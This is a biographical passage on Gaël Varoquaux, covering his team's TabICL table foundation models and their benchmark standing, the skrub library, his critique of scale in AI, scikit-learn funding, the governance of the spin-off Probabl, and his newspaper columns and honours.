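In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Varoquaux compared methods on typical tables and found that models built from decision trees still beat deep learning, which already dominated work on images and language. A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time, for example by whether a patient is over 60. Varoquaux (2026), in *2025 highlights*, explains that this suits tables because each column usually means something by itself. Replacing age and blood pressure with their sum and difference would lose no information, but the new columns would be much less meaningful. An ordinary neural network treats both versions alike, so it doesn't benefit from the meaning of the original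 columns.

The finding no longer holds for the best neural networks. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) describes trees as the long-standing winners on tables, but reports that table foundation models, a new type of model, often equal or beat them. Grinsztajn now works on such models at Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, and is the first author of its May 2026 report, *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026).

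The first TabPFN, from 2022, could handle about 1,000 rows and 100 columns. TabPFNv2 raised this to 10,000 rows and 500 columns in January 2025. A month later, *TabICL* presented Soda's own model. Jingang Qu and David Holzmüller wrote the paper with Varoquaux and Le Morvan.

### How TabICL works

TabICL treats prediction as filling in a column. In the hospital example, the model would get all 100 patients at once, with the last column blank for the 20 test patients. It would fill in the blanks in one pass without changing its parameters, whereas a scikit-learn classifier would first have to train on the other 80 patients. This is called in-context learning, and chatbots do something similar when a user shows them a few solved examples before asking a question.

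To learn how to do this, the model needs practice on millions of tables with known answers. The team simulated them. For each table, the program draws a random network of variables and calculates every variable c from those that feed into it:

c = f(parents of c) + noise

It then turns some of the variables into columns and makes one of them the target. During training, the model adjusts its parameters θ to reduce its average error over all these tables D:

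L(θ) = E_D [ −log q_θ( y_test | x_test, D_train ) ]

Here q_θ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer for a test row, given the row's other columns and the training rows. The penalty is small when this probability is high and grows very large as it approaches zero.

The model's assumptions about data depend on the choice of f. In 70% of the simulated tables, f came from a random neural network. In the other 30%, at Grinsztajn's suggestion, it came from decision trees fitted to pure noise. As a result, TabICL draws flexible boundaries between classes, but they tend to run parallel to the axes, like those of a decision tree.

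TabICL and TabPFN are both transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A transformer relies on attention, an operation that compares every item with every other, so doubling the number of items quadruples the work. TabPFNv2 alternates between comparing the cells within each row and the cells within each column. TabICL separates the work into stages:

1. The first network reads one column at a time and gives each cell a code that reflects the column's distribution, for instance whether it is lopsided. It compares the cells with 128 summary vectors instead of with each other, so the cost rises only in proportion to the number of rows.
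2. A second network compares the cells within each row and compresses the row into 512 numbers, however many columns there were.
3. The last network compares whole rows with one another and predicts the missing values. Test rows can draw on training rows but not on each other.

For a table with n rows and p columns, TabPFNv2's computation grows as np² + pn² and TabICL's as np² + n². With 10,000 rows and 100 columns, np² is 10⁸ and pn² is 10¹⁰, so the second term accounts for nearly all of TabPFNv2's computation. TabICL's second term is only n², or 10⁸.

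| Size of table | TabPFNv2, formula | TabICL, formula | TabPFNv2, measured | TabICL, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rows × 10 columns | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 2 s | 1 s |
| 10,000 rows × 100 columns | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 100 s | 20 s |

For the larger table, the formulas give a 50-fold difference, but TabICL was only five times faster. The formulas leave out constant factors, such as the number of layers and how many numbers represent each item. They predict how the amount of computation grows with the size of the table, and TabICL's measured advantage did grow on the larger table.

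TabICL's first stage recognises a column by its distribution, so it can confuse two columns that have the same one. In the well-known balance scale dataset, all four columns take the same five values equally often, so many different rows ended up with identical codes. The team solved this by also encoding each column's position. But column order means nothing in a table, so they shuffle the columns, predict again and average the results.

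Qu and colleagues tested TabICL on 188 datasets and found it about as accurate as TabPFNv2, with both well ahead of the other methods tested. On tables with more than 10,000 rows, TabICL beat both TabPFNv2 and CatBoost, a leading tree method, although TabPFNv2 could use only 30,000 training rows before running out of memory. TabICL took about 1.1 seconds per 1,000 rows, compared with three minutes to tune CatBoost. The comparison somewhat favoured the two table foundation models, which averaged 32 predictions each, while the other neural networks made only one. The first version of TabICL could predict only categories, not quantities such as price.

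### TabICLv2 and the 2026 rankings

*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit and rebuilt much of the rest. The same four people wrote the paper, and Varoquaux now also listed Probabl as an affiliation. Holzmüller designed the new simulator, Qu did most of the experiments, and Varoquaux joined the other three in steering the project each week.

The new version deals with a weakness of attention in large tables. Attention gives each training row a score s and then a weight proportional to eˢ. Suppose one row is relevant, with a score of 5, and N others are irrelevant, with scores of 0. The relevant row gets a weight of

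e⁵ / (e⁵ + N)

which is 60% for 100 irrelevant rows but only 1.5% for 10,000. The signal fades although nothing about the relevant row has changed. TabICLv2 multiplies the scores by a learned factor that depends on log N. If the relevant row's score becomes a × log N, its weight is Nᵃ/(Nᵃ + N), and this stays close to 1 in large tables as long as a is greater than 1. In a toy test with one relevant row among 15,000 misleading ones, the model still got every answer right.

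But the new simulator mattered most. The new architecture did worse than the original TabICL when the team trained it on the old simulated tables, and the old architecture did no better than before when trained on the new ones. Apparently, the new architecture needed more varied examples, which the old one could not use.

TabICLv2 has about 28 million parameters. Its training used about 35 million simulated tables, compared with 83 million for TabICL, and took the equivalent of 24.5 days on one H100, a fast Nvidia processor. It can process a million rows and 500 columns in under eight minutes. At publication, it beat the previous leader, a tuned version of TabPFN-2.5, on two large benchmarks without being tuned itself. Soda also released the code for the simulator and the training, so others can build their own version.

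Its lead lasted only a few months. The usual reference is TabArena, a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, designed to update continually. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three matches in four. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives these results for September 2026:

| Model | Elo | Training time per 1,000 rows |
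|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1910 | 2.0 s |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 s |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1.3 s |
| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 0.7 s |
| LightGBM (trees), tuned and combined | 1404 | 417 s |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1178 | 2.0 s |

TabICLv2 should therefore beat the best tuned trees in about 72% of comparisons and lose to TabPFN-3.5-Thinking in about 88%. Some of the people behind the TabArena benchmark also have ties to the models it compares. Nick Erickson and Lennart Purucker, who led the TabArena paper, now work at Prior Labs, and Holzmüller co-wrote the paper.

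A consultancy without a model of its own found similar results. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026) tested 13 models on 19 datasets in October and ranked TabICLv2 sixth and LimiX-2, from the company StableAI, first. The three boosted-tree methods won on none of the datasets. They were at a disadvantage because they ran with default settings, but in the TabArena results they lose even after tuning. Trees are still much faster. XGBoost took 0.3 seconds per round without a graphics processor, TabICLv2 took 3.1 seconds with one, and LimiX-2 took 112.

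Both rankings mostly use tables in which the test rows resemble the training rows. The advantage shrinks when a model has to predict for a hospital or country absent from its training data, or for a later period. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 came first overall on BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such cases, but that tuned conventional neural networks did better on unseen groups, later periods and large tables. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional models on unseen groups and later periods. BeyondArena is probably the more realistic test for the health data that Soda wants to work with.

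### Skrub and messy tables

All these models start from one tidy table, but real data seldom come that way. A hospital may keep patients in one table and prescriptions in another, with several prescriptions per patient, and spell the same drug three ways. Varoquaux's team develops skrub, a Python library for preparing tables for machine learning. Its TableVectorizer turns a table with dates, categories and text into numbers that a scikit-learn model can use. Another tool, DataOps, records the steps that join and summarise several tables. The user can then repeat the same steps on data from new patients, or cross-validate the whole process instead of only the final model.

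Sometimes a prediction needs information from outside the user's own data, such as each city's population and average income when predicting house prices. In a study led by Alexis Cvetkov-Iliev, the team converted entries of this kind from a large general-knowledge database into lists of numbers that can be added to any table. On seven prediction tasks, these numbers could do better than features that experts had built by hand. A later project studied how to find helpful tables in a large, disorderly collection. Varoquaux reports that, for a fixed amount of computing, it was better to use a simple search and use the remaining computing for a good predictor, which could ignore the irrelevant columns.

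Text inside tables is still difficult. TabICLv2 does not use the meaning of words or column names, so it treats "aspirin" as just another category. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark from Soda, collects 108 real tables that contain text, because earlier benchmarks had mostly left text out. Small text models were good enough when the text was mainly categories. Large language models were more useful for free text, but their output needed further processing before a predictor could use it well.

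### The argument about scale

In 2025 Varoquaux published a paper with Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental impact of AI, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They argued that researchers and companies had come to treat size as the source of success in AI, although benchmark results show that larger models are not always better. Meanwhile, the pursuit of size was quickly increasing electricity use, producing training datasets too large for anyone to check, and giving more influence to the companies that can afford the computers. They recommended that academics pursue questions that matter at any scale, such as causality and uncertainty, that reviewers and editors stop asking for bigger experiments, and that every paper report how much computing it used. Varoquaux added that he wanted progress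 that uses fewer resources, and that he feared research on tables was also entering "a race for scale". TabICL, which runs on modest hardware, was partly his response to this concern.

The main reply is that larger models have kept bringing large gains, and the 2026 rankings support this even for tables. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, about four times as many as TabPFN-3 and eight times as many as TabICLv2. It should beat TabPFN-3 in about four comparisons out of five. Prior Labs attributes this to the larger network, better simulated data and a better encoding of the cells, but does not separate their effects. Its report also has some evidence for Varoquaux's side. A smaller version with 84 million parameters, TabPFN-3.5-Fast, runs up to three times faster than TabPFN-3 and is still about 150 points ahead of it.

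## Probabl, public roles and honours

Soda gives its software away, as scikit-learn's developers always have, and Varoquaux has spent more than a decade looking for money to pay the people who maintain it.

### Paying for scikit-learn

According to Varoquaux, the scikit-learn team soon decided it could not rely on volunteers alone. He applied for grants, and Inria often paid developers on his team out of its own budget.

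As the library grew, public grants became harder to win. In 2019 Varoquaux wrote that funding had become "next to impossible" to get, and that government money involved too much politics and risk. A central government agency had told him that open-source developers were destroying value by giving away the results of research. He turned instead to private sponsors, who gave money through a foundation at Inria. François Goupil ran the sponsors' consortium as its chief operating officer. Some companies also helped by hiring someone who then became a core developer.

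Varoquaux thinks the qualities that make a library good also make it hard to fund. Software companies often make their money by locking customers in or selling access to data, whereas scikit-learn is free, light and easy to replace. Commercial products such as Splunk and Amazon's SageMaker build on it but, he complained, give nothing back to open source. Senior managers rarely know its name because it never appears in their budgets.

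The French government changed this with an offer around 2021. It challenged the Inria team to turn scikit-learn and the tools around it into a "data-science commons", and promised tens of millions of euros. France wanted to keep some technological independence in how it handles data, especially sensitive data. Sifted, a European startup news site, dates the formal mandate, part of the national AI strategy, to 2022.

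The government also set conditions: a plan for the project to support itself, and private investors to back that plan. Varoquaux had many meetings and wrote many documents about the technical side, but of the business side he wrote, "To be honest, this is not what I'm good at."

### Yann Lechelle and the move out of Inria

He and Goupil approached Yann Lechelle, a software engineer and serial entrepreneur who had run the French cloud company Scaleway. In a 2024 episode of the Practical AI podcast, *scikit-learn & data science you own*, Lechelle recalled that the team had accepted that the project should break even, but a research centre had no experience of doing that. He was not a data scientist, so he first looked into the quality of the code and the community. The French state was offering to fund scikit-learn, but he found that only 3% of downloads came from France, compared with about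 22% from the United States.

Together they designed Probabl, an Inria spin-off. Wolf (2025) gives 2023 as its founding year, but the work began in February 2024, when Inria's whole scikit-learn team moved there. Adrin Jalali, a core developer in Berlin, joined them. By June, nine people at Probabl were working on open source and had chosen eight libraries to maintain, including joblib, fairlearn (which helps developers check models for discrimination) and imbalanced-learn (for data in which one category is rare).

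Varoquaux is one of Probabl's founders. Sifted reports 13 founders, including Lechelle, while Probabl reports 14. About ten are scikit-learn maintainers, mostly from Inria.

### What Probabl sells

Varoquaux ruled out two common ways of making money from open source. In the "open core" model, a company gives away a basic version of its software and sells the complete one. In dual licensing, it releases the software under a restrictive free licence and charges businesses that want to avoid the restrictions. Both models give the company a reason to make the free version less attractive. Varoquaux wanted Probabl to benefit from scikit-learn being as complete as possible. He cited Red Hat as an example, which sells services and products around Linux and has helped Linux spread far beyond Red Hat's own customers.

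In 2024 he described a plan to combine professional services, support and sponsorship contracts, and a product for large organisations. The product would add features that open-source developers seldom work on, such as access control, links to a company's staff directory and help with regulations. For example, one hospital can use the free library alone to train a model that predicts which patients will return within a month, but a chain of hospitals with fifty analysts might pay for a system that records who trained each model and on which data.

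The product is called Skore. In October 2025 a pharmaceutical company, a bank and a luxury-goods company were testing it, according to The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*. All three already used scikit-learn. Probabl announced Skore's launch on 5 March 2026. Skore runs as an online service, but Lechelle says customers can leave at any time and run the open-source tools themselves.

Probabl may find it hard to keep the free library and the paid product separate. Guillaume Lemaitre, a scikit-learn maintainer and co-founder of Probabl, said on the podcast that the team wanted better ways to evaluate and inspect models, either inside scikit-learn or in a connected library. Because Probabl sells a tool for keeping track of models, it will sometimes have to decide whether to put such a feature in the paid product or the free library, and choosing the free library may cost it a sale.

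Probabl also sells certificates. Lechelle said its first official scikit-learn exam drew 600 registrations in a couple of days without advertising, many of them from India, where people who work remotely for foreign clients need proof of their skills. The exams are now part of a programme called Skolar. By October 2026, when Lechelle and two colleagues gave an interview for Code for Thought's *From research to startup*, Probabl had also set up an online catalogue, scikit-learn central, and agreed with Intel to make scikit-learn faster on Intel's hardware.

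### The investors

In October 2025 Probabl raised €13 million, bringing its total funding to €18.5 million. The venture capital firm Serena led the round with Capital Fund Management, an investment firm that manages $20 billion and uses scikit-learn. Two earlier backers, Mozilla Ventures and French Tech Souveraineté, a state fund run by the public bank Bpifrance, invested again. Lechelle called it the largest seed funding in Europe for a commercial open-source company. By 2024 about 70 individuals had also invested, including scikit-learn contributors who do not work for Probabl.

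Probabl has about 35 employees. At an assumed €100,000 each per year, they would cost €3.5 million a year, and the €13 million would last less than four years without other income. Lechelle described the open-source team as a "cost center" by design, which the company's other activities have to fund.

He aims to list the company on the stock market rather than sell it, so that it can continue its mission and more people can invest.

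Lechelle argued that venture capitalists want such large returns that startups often have to change their attitude to their community and even their licence. Before founding the company, he drew up several safeguards against this. Shareholders and the board would eventually be split into three voting groups: outside investors, founders and employees, and public institutions. If each group had a third of the votes, investors could not force through a change alone, but they and the founders' group could still outvote the public institutions.

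Probabl's bylaws commit it to creating open-source software for data science, under a French law for companies with a stated mission. Inria still owns the scikit-learn brand. Probabl is the brand's official operator and can lose the name if it abandons the mission. Inria's ownership of the brand is probably the strongest safeguard, because the BSD licence lets anyone, including Probabl, use the code in a closed product. According to scikit-learn, Inria also holds the copyright on what its employees wrote, but that doesn't let it stop such use.

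### One employer, many maintainers

Even with these safeguards, one company now employs many of the people who decide what goes into scikit-learn. Lemaitre estimated that about half of the core team was in or around Paris and Probabl, with the other half spread around the world. Probabl could steer the library towards what its customers want. If it ran out of money, the project would suddenly lose many of its full-time developers. Inria used to employ many of the same people, so the concentration is not new, but unlike Probabl, Inria has no shareholders.

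Varoquaux replied that scikit-learn needs a broad community, and that Probabl should not get in the way of other businesses that contribute to the project. As evidence, he cited one of the company's first acts. Lemaitre applied to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, for a grant to pay a scikit-learn developer at another company, Quansight. The money would go through the non-profit NumFOCUS, not Probabl. Varoquaux admitted that one reason was practical, since Probabl had no operations outside Europe.

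Every six months, according to Lemaitre, the team also reviews the items the community has defined and announces which ones it has the staff to work on. Jalali published a list of priorities in March 2026, so the practice has continued beyond the company's first year. Sponsors who pay more can discuss the roadmap with Probabl, but Lechelle said the company would refuse sponsorship for a feature that made no sense to the community. A business that still wanted the feature could pay another part of the company for separate software.

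The founders did not change scikit-learn's rules. Under its governance document, core contributors look for a decision that none of them objects to. Any of them can call a vote, and a proposal then needs two thirds of the votes cast. If no option gets that many, a small technical committee decides. If half the voters worked for Probabl and all voted the same way, they could not pass a proposal by themselves, but they could stop anyone else's from reaching two thirds and send it to the committee.

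The rules protect less well against everyday influence. Most changes never come to a formal vote, and people paid full-time can review more code than volunteers. Jérémie du Boisberranger, for instance, was preparing scikit-learn's releases at Probabl in 2024. The published priorities help because outsiders can see what the paid developers have chosen to work on, and object.

### Varoquaux's own position

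As a civil servant, Varoquaux needed permission to take part in the company, and he wrote that the checks took "a long long time". In June 2024 he explained that he could spend 10% of his time, about half a day a week, as a scientific and open-source adviser to Probabl. The company did not pay him, and his whole salary came from Inria, which had not given him a raise for the new role. He owned shares as a founder, but his stake was one of the smallest because his part in the company was small.

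In January 2026 Varoquaux became Probabl's chief science officer. He described the job as using knowledge of machine learning, data science and open source to inform the company's strategy. He also wrote that he enjoyed working with people from marketing and product research, whose culture differs from that of scikit-learn's developers. In March, for the company's blog, he interviewed Andy Terrel of Nvidia about running scikit-learn on graphics processors.

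The new title suggests a larger role than an adviser's, but Varoquaux did not announce any change to his hours, pay or shares. The terms he published in 2024 are the latest known, and they may be out of date. He remains at Inria, where Academia Europaea still listed him as a research director and head of Soda in August 2026.

His two jobs overlap. Skrub, the library for preparing messy tables, comes from Soda, his public research team, and Probabl also develops it. If Soda's researchers improve skrub, they help a company in which their director owns shares, though anyone else can use the improvements too because skrub is open source. This kind of overlap is why the French state looks closely at such arrangements.

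### The AI committee and Les Echos

In 2023 the French government appointed Varoquaux to its committee on artificial intelligence, a panel of experts that advised it on national strategy. The committee, led by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, delivered its report in March 2024, with 25 recommendations on subjects such as training, computing power and access to data.

He also writes a science column for the business newspaper *Les Echos* and publishes English versions among the science posts on his website. Many of the columns explain how language models work, including whether they reason or recite text from the internet, and why they do better when they break a question into parts. In a 2026 column, he argues that these models are better at interpretation than at certainties, because their vagueness is a handicap for simple facts but helps them deal with complex subjects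 and different cultural points of view.

In early 2025 he wrote about Go, a game in which an AI had been beating the best players since 2017. He thought such "super intelligence" was rare but could also emerge in fundamental mathematics. A program can use the rules to determine who has won a game of Go, and it can check a formal proof line by line, so in both fields it can train without a human marking its work.

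Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing 100 points in a row gives 99 such pairs, and placing them in a 10 × 10 grid gives 180. He conjectured that even in the best arrangement, the number could grow only slightly faster than n.

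Varoquaux responded with a column called "Will Intellectual Bulldozers Solve Math?" He accepted that the machine had succeeded where the best human minds had failed for decades. For him, the interesting question was what AI really changes about people's professions, beyond mathematics.

His second column, "How much plagiarism is there in the mathematical genius of big AI?", was more critical. OpenAI's systems were solving one famous problem after another, but some researchers recognised in the solutions their own unfinished work, which they had explored with the same AI tools. Varoquaux asked how an idea gets from a conversation to a discovery.

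Suppose a mathematician discusses a half-finished approach with a chatbot, and a later model solves the problem the same way. The company may have trained the new model on the conversation, or the model may have reached the same idea from published papers. The mathematician can't tell which, because only the company knows what was in the training data.

A related dispute concerns ideas that were already public. OpenAI's Astra model settled the soficity problem, which asks whether permutations of finite sets can approximate every infinite group, a mathematical structure that describes symmetry. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's researchers had done their best to credit these ideas in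 their paper, and blamed the company's publicity for leaving them out. This case supports the complaint about credit, but it isn't evidence that ideas leak from private conversations, because anyone could have read the two papers.

### Honours and a "bitter" victory

The 2019 and 2022 prizes went to scikit-learn, but Varoquaux has since received several honours in his own name. A presidential decree made him a knight (*chevalier*) of the National Order of Merit in 2024. UCLouvain, a Belgian university, gave him an honorary doctorate in 2025, and Academia Europaea elected him to its informatics section in 2026.

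At UCLouvain, Varoquaux (2025) argued in *Science must drive the narratives that shape society* that academics share responsibility for how society talks about technology, because people trust universities to consolidate knowledge. For AI, he called for a sober assessment "without false promises and blind spots". He also defended open technology on scientific grounds, since other researchers can study and share it.

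Varoquaux published his Order of Merit acceptance speech on 10 October 2025, the year after the decree and a few days before Probabl announced its €13 million. He described two battles, one for science and one to make its tools available to everyone through open source. Two decades later, he said, both had been won. Open source was everywhere, and companies were raising billions for statistical algorithms. But he called the victory "bitter" and asked what good it had done if Elon Musk could buy Twitter, the channel through which such tools act on the world, and turn it into "a fascist machine".

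From this he concluded that science and open source need economic ambition to succeed, because they act within a society where the means of action are mostly economic. Money can buy Twitter, he said, but it can also finance Wikipedia. This belief had led him, to his "great surprise", to take an interest in business and finance. By the time of the speech he had been involved in Probabl for more than a year, so he was explaining a choice he had already made. His argument also fits his long struggle to find funding for scikit-learn.

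He did not want to reduce everything to economics, and pointed out that scikit-learn's developers had created enormous wealth with few resources because they believed in what they were doing. He said he had always been wary of individual awards, since success is rarely one person's work. He accepted the medal anyway because he thought that symbols influence a society's choices and that science and free software risk being "invisible, unheard, and powerless".
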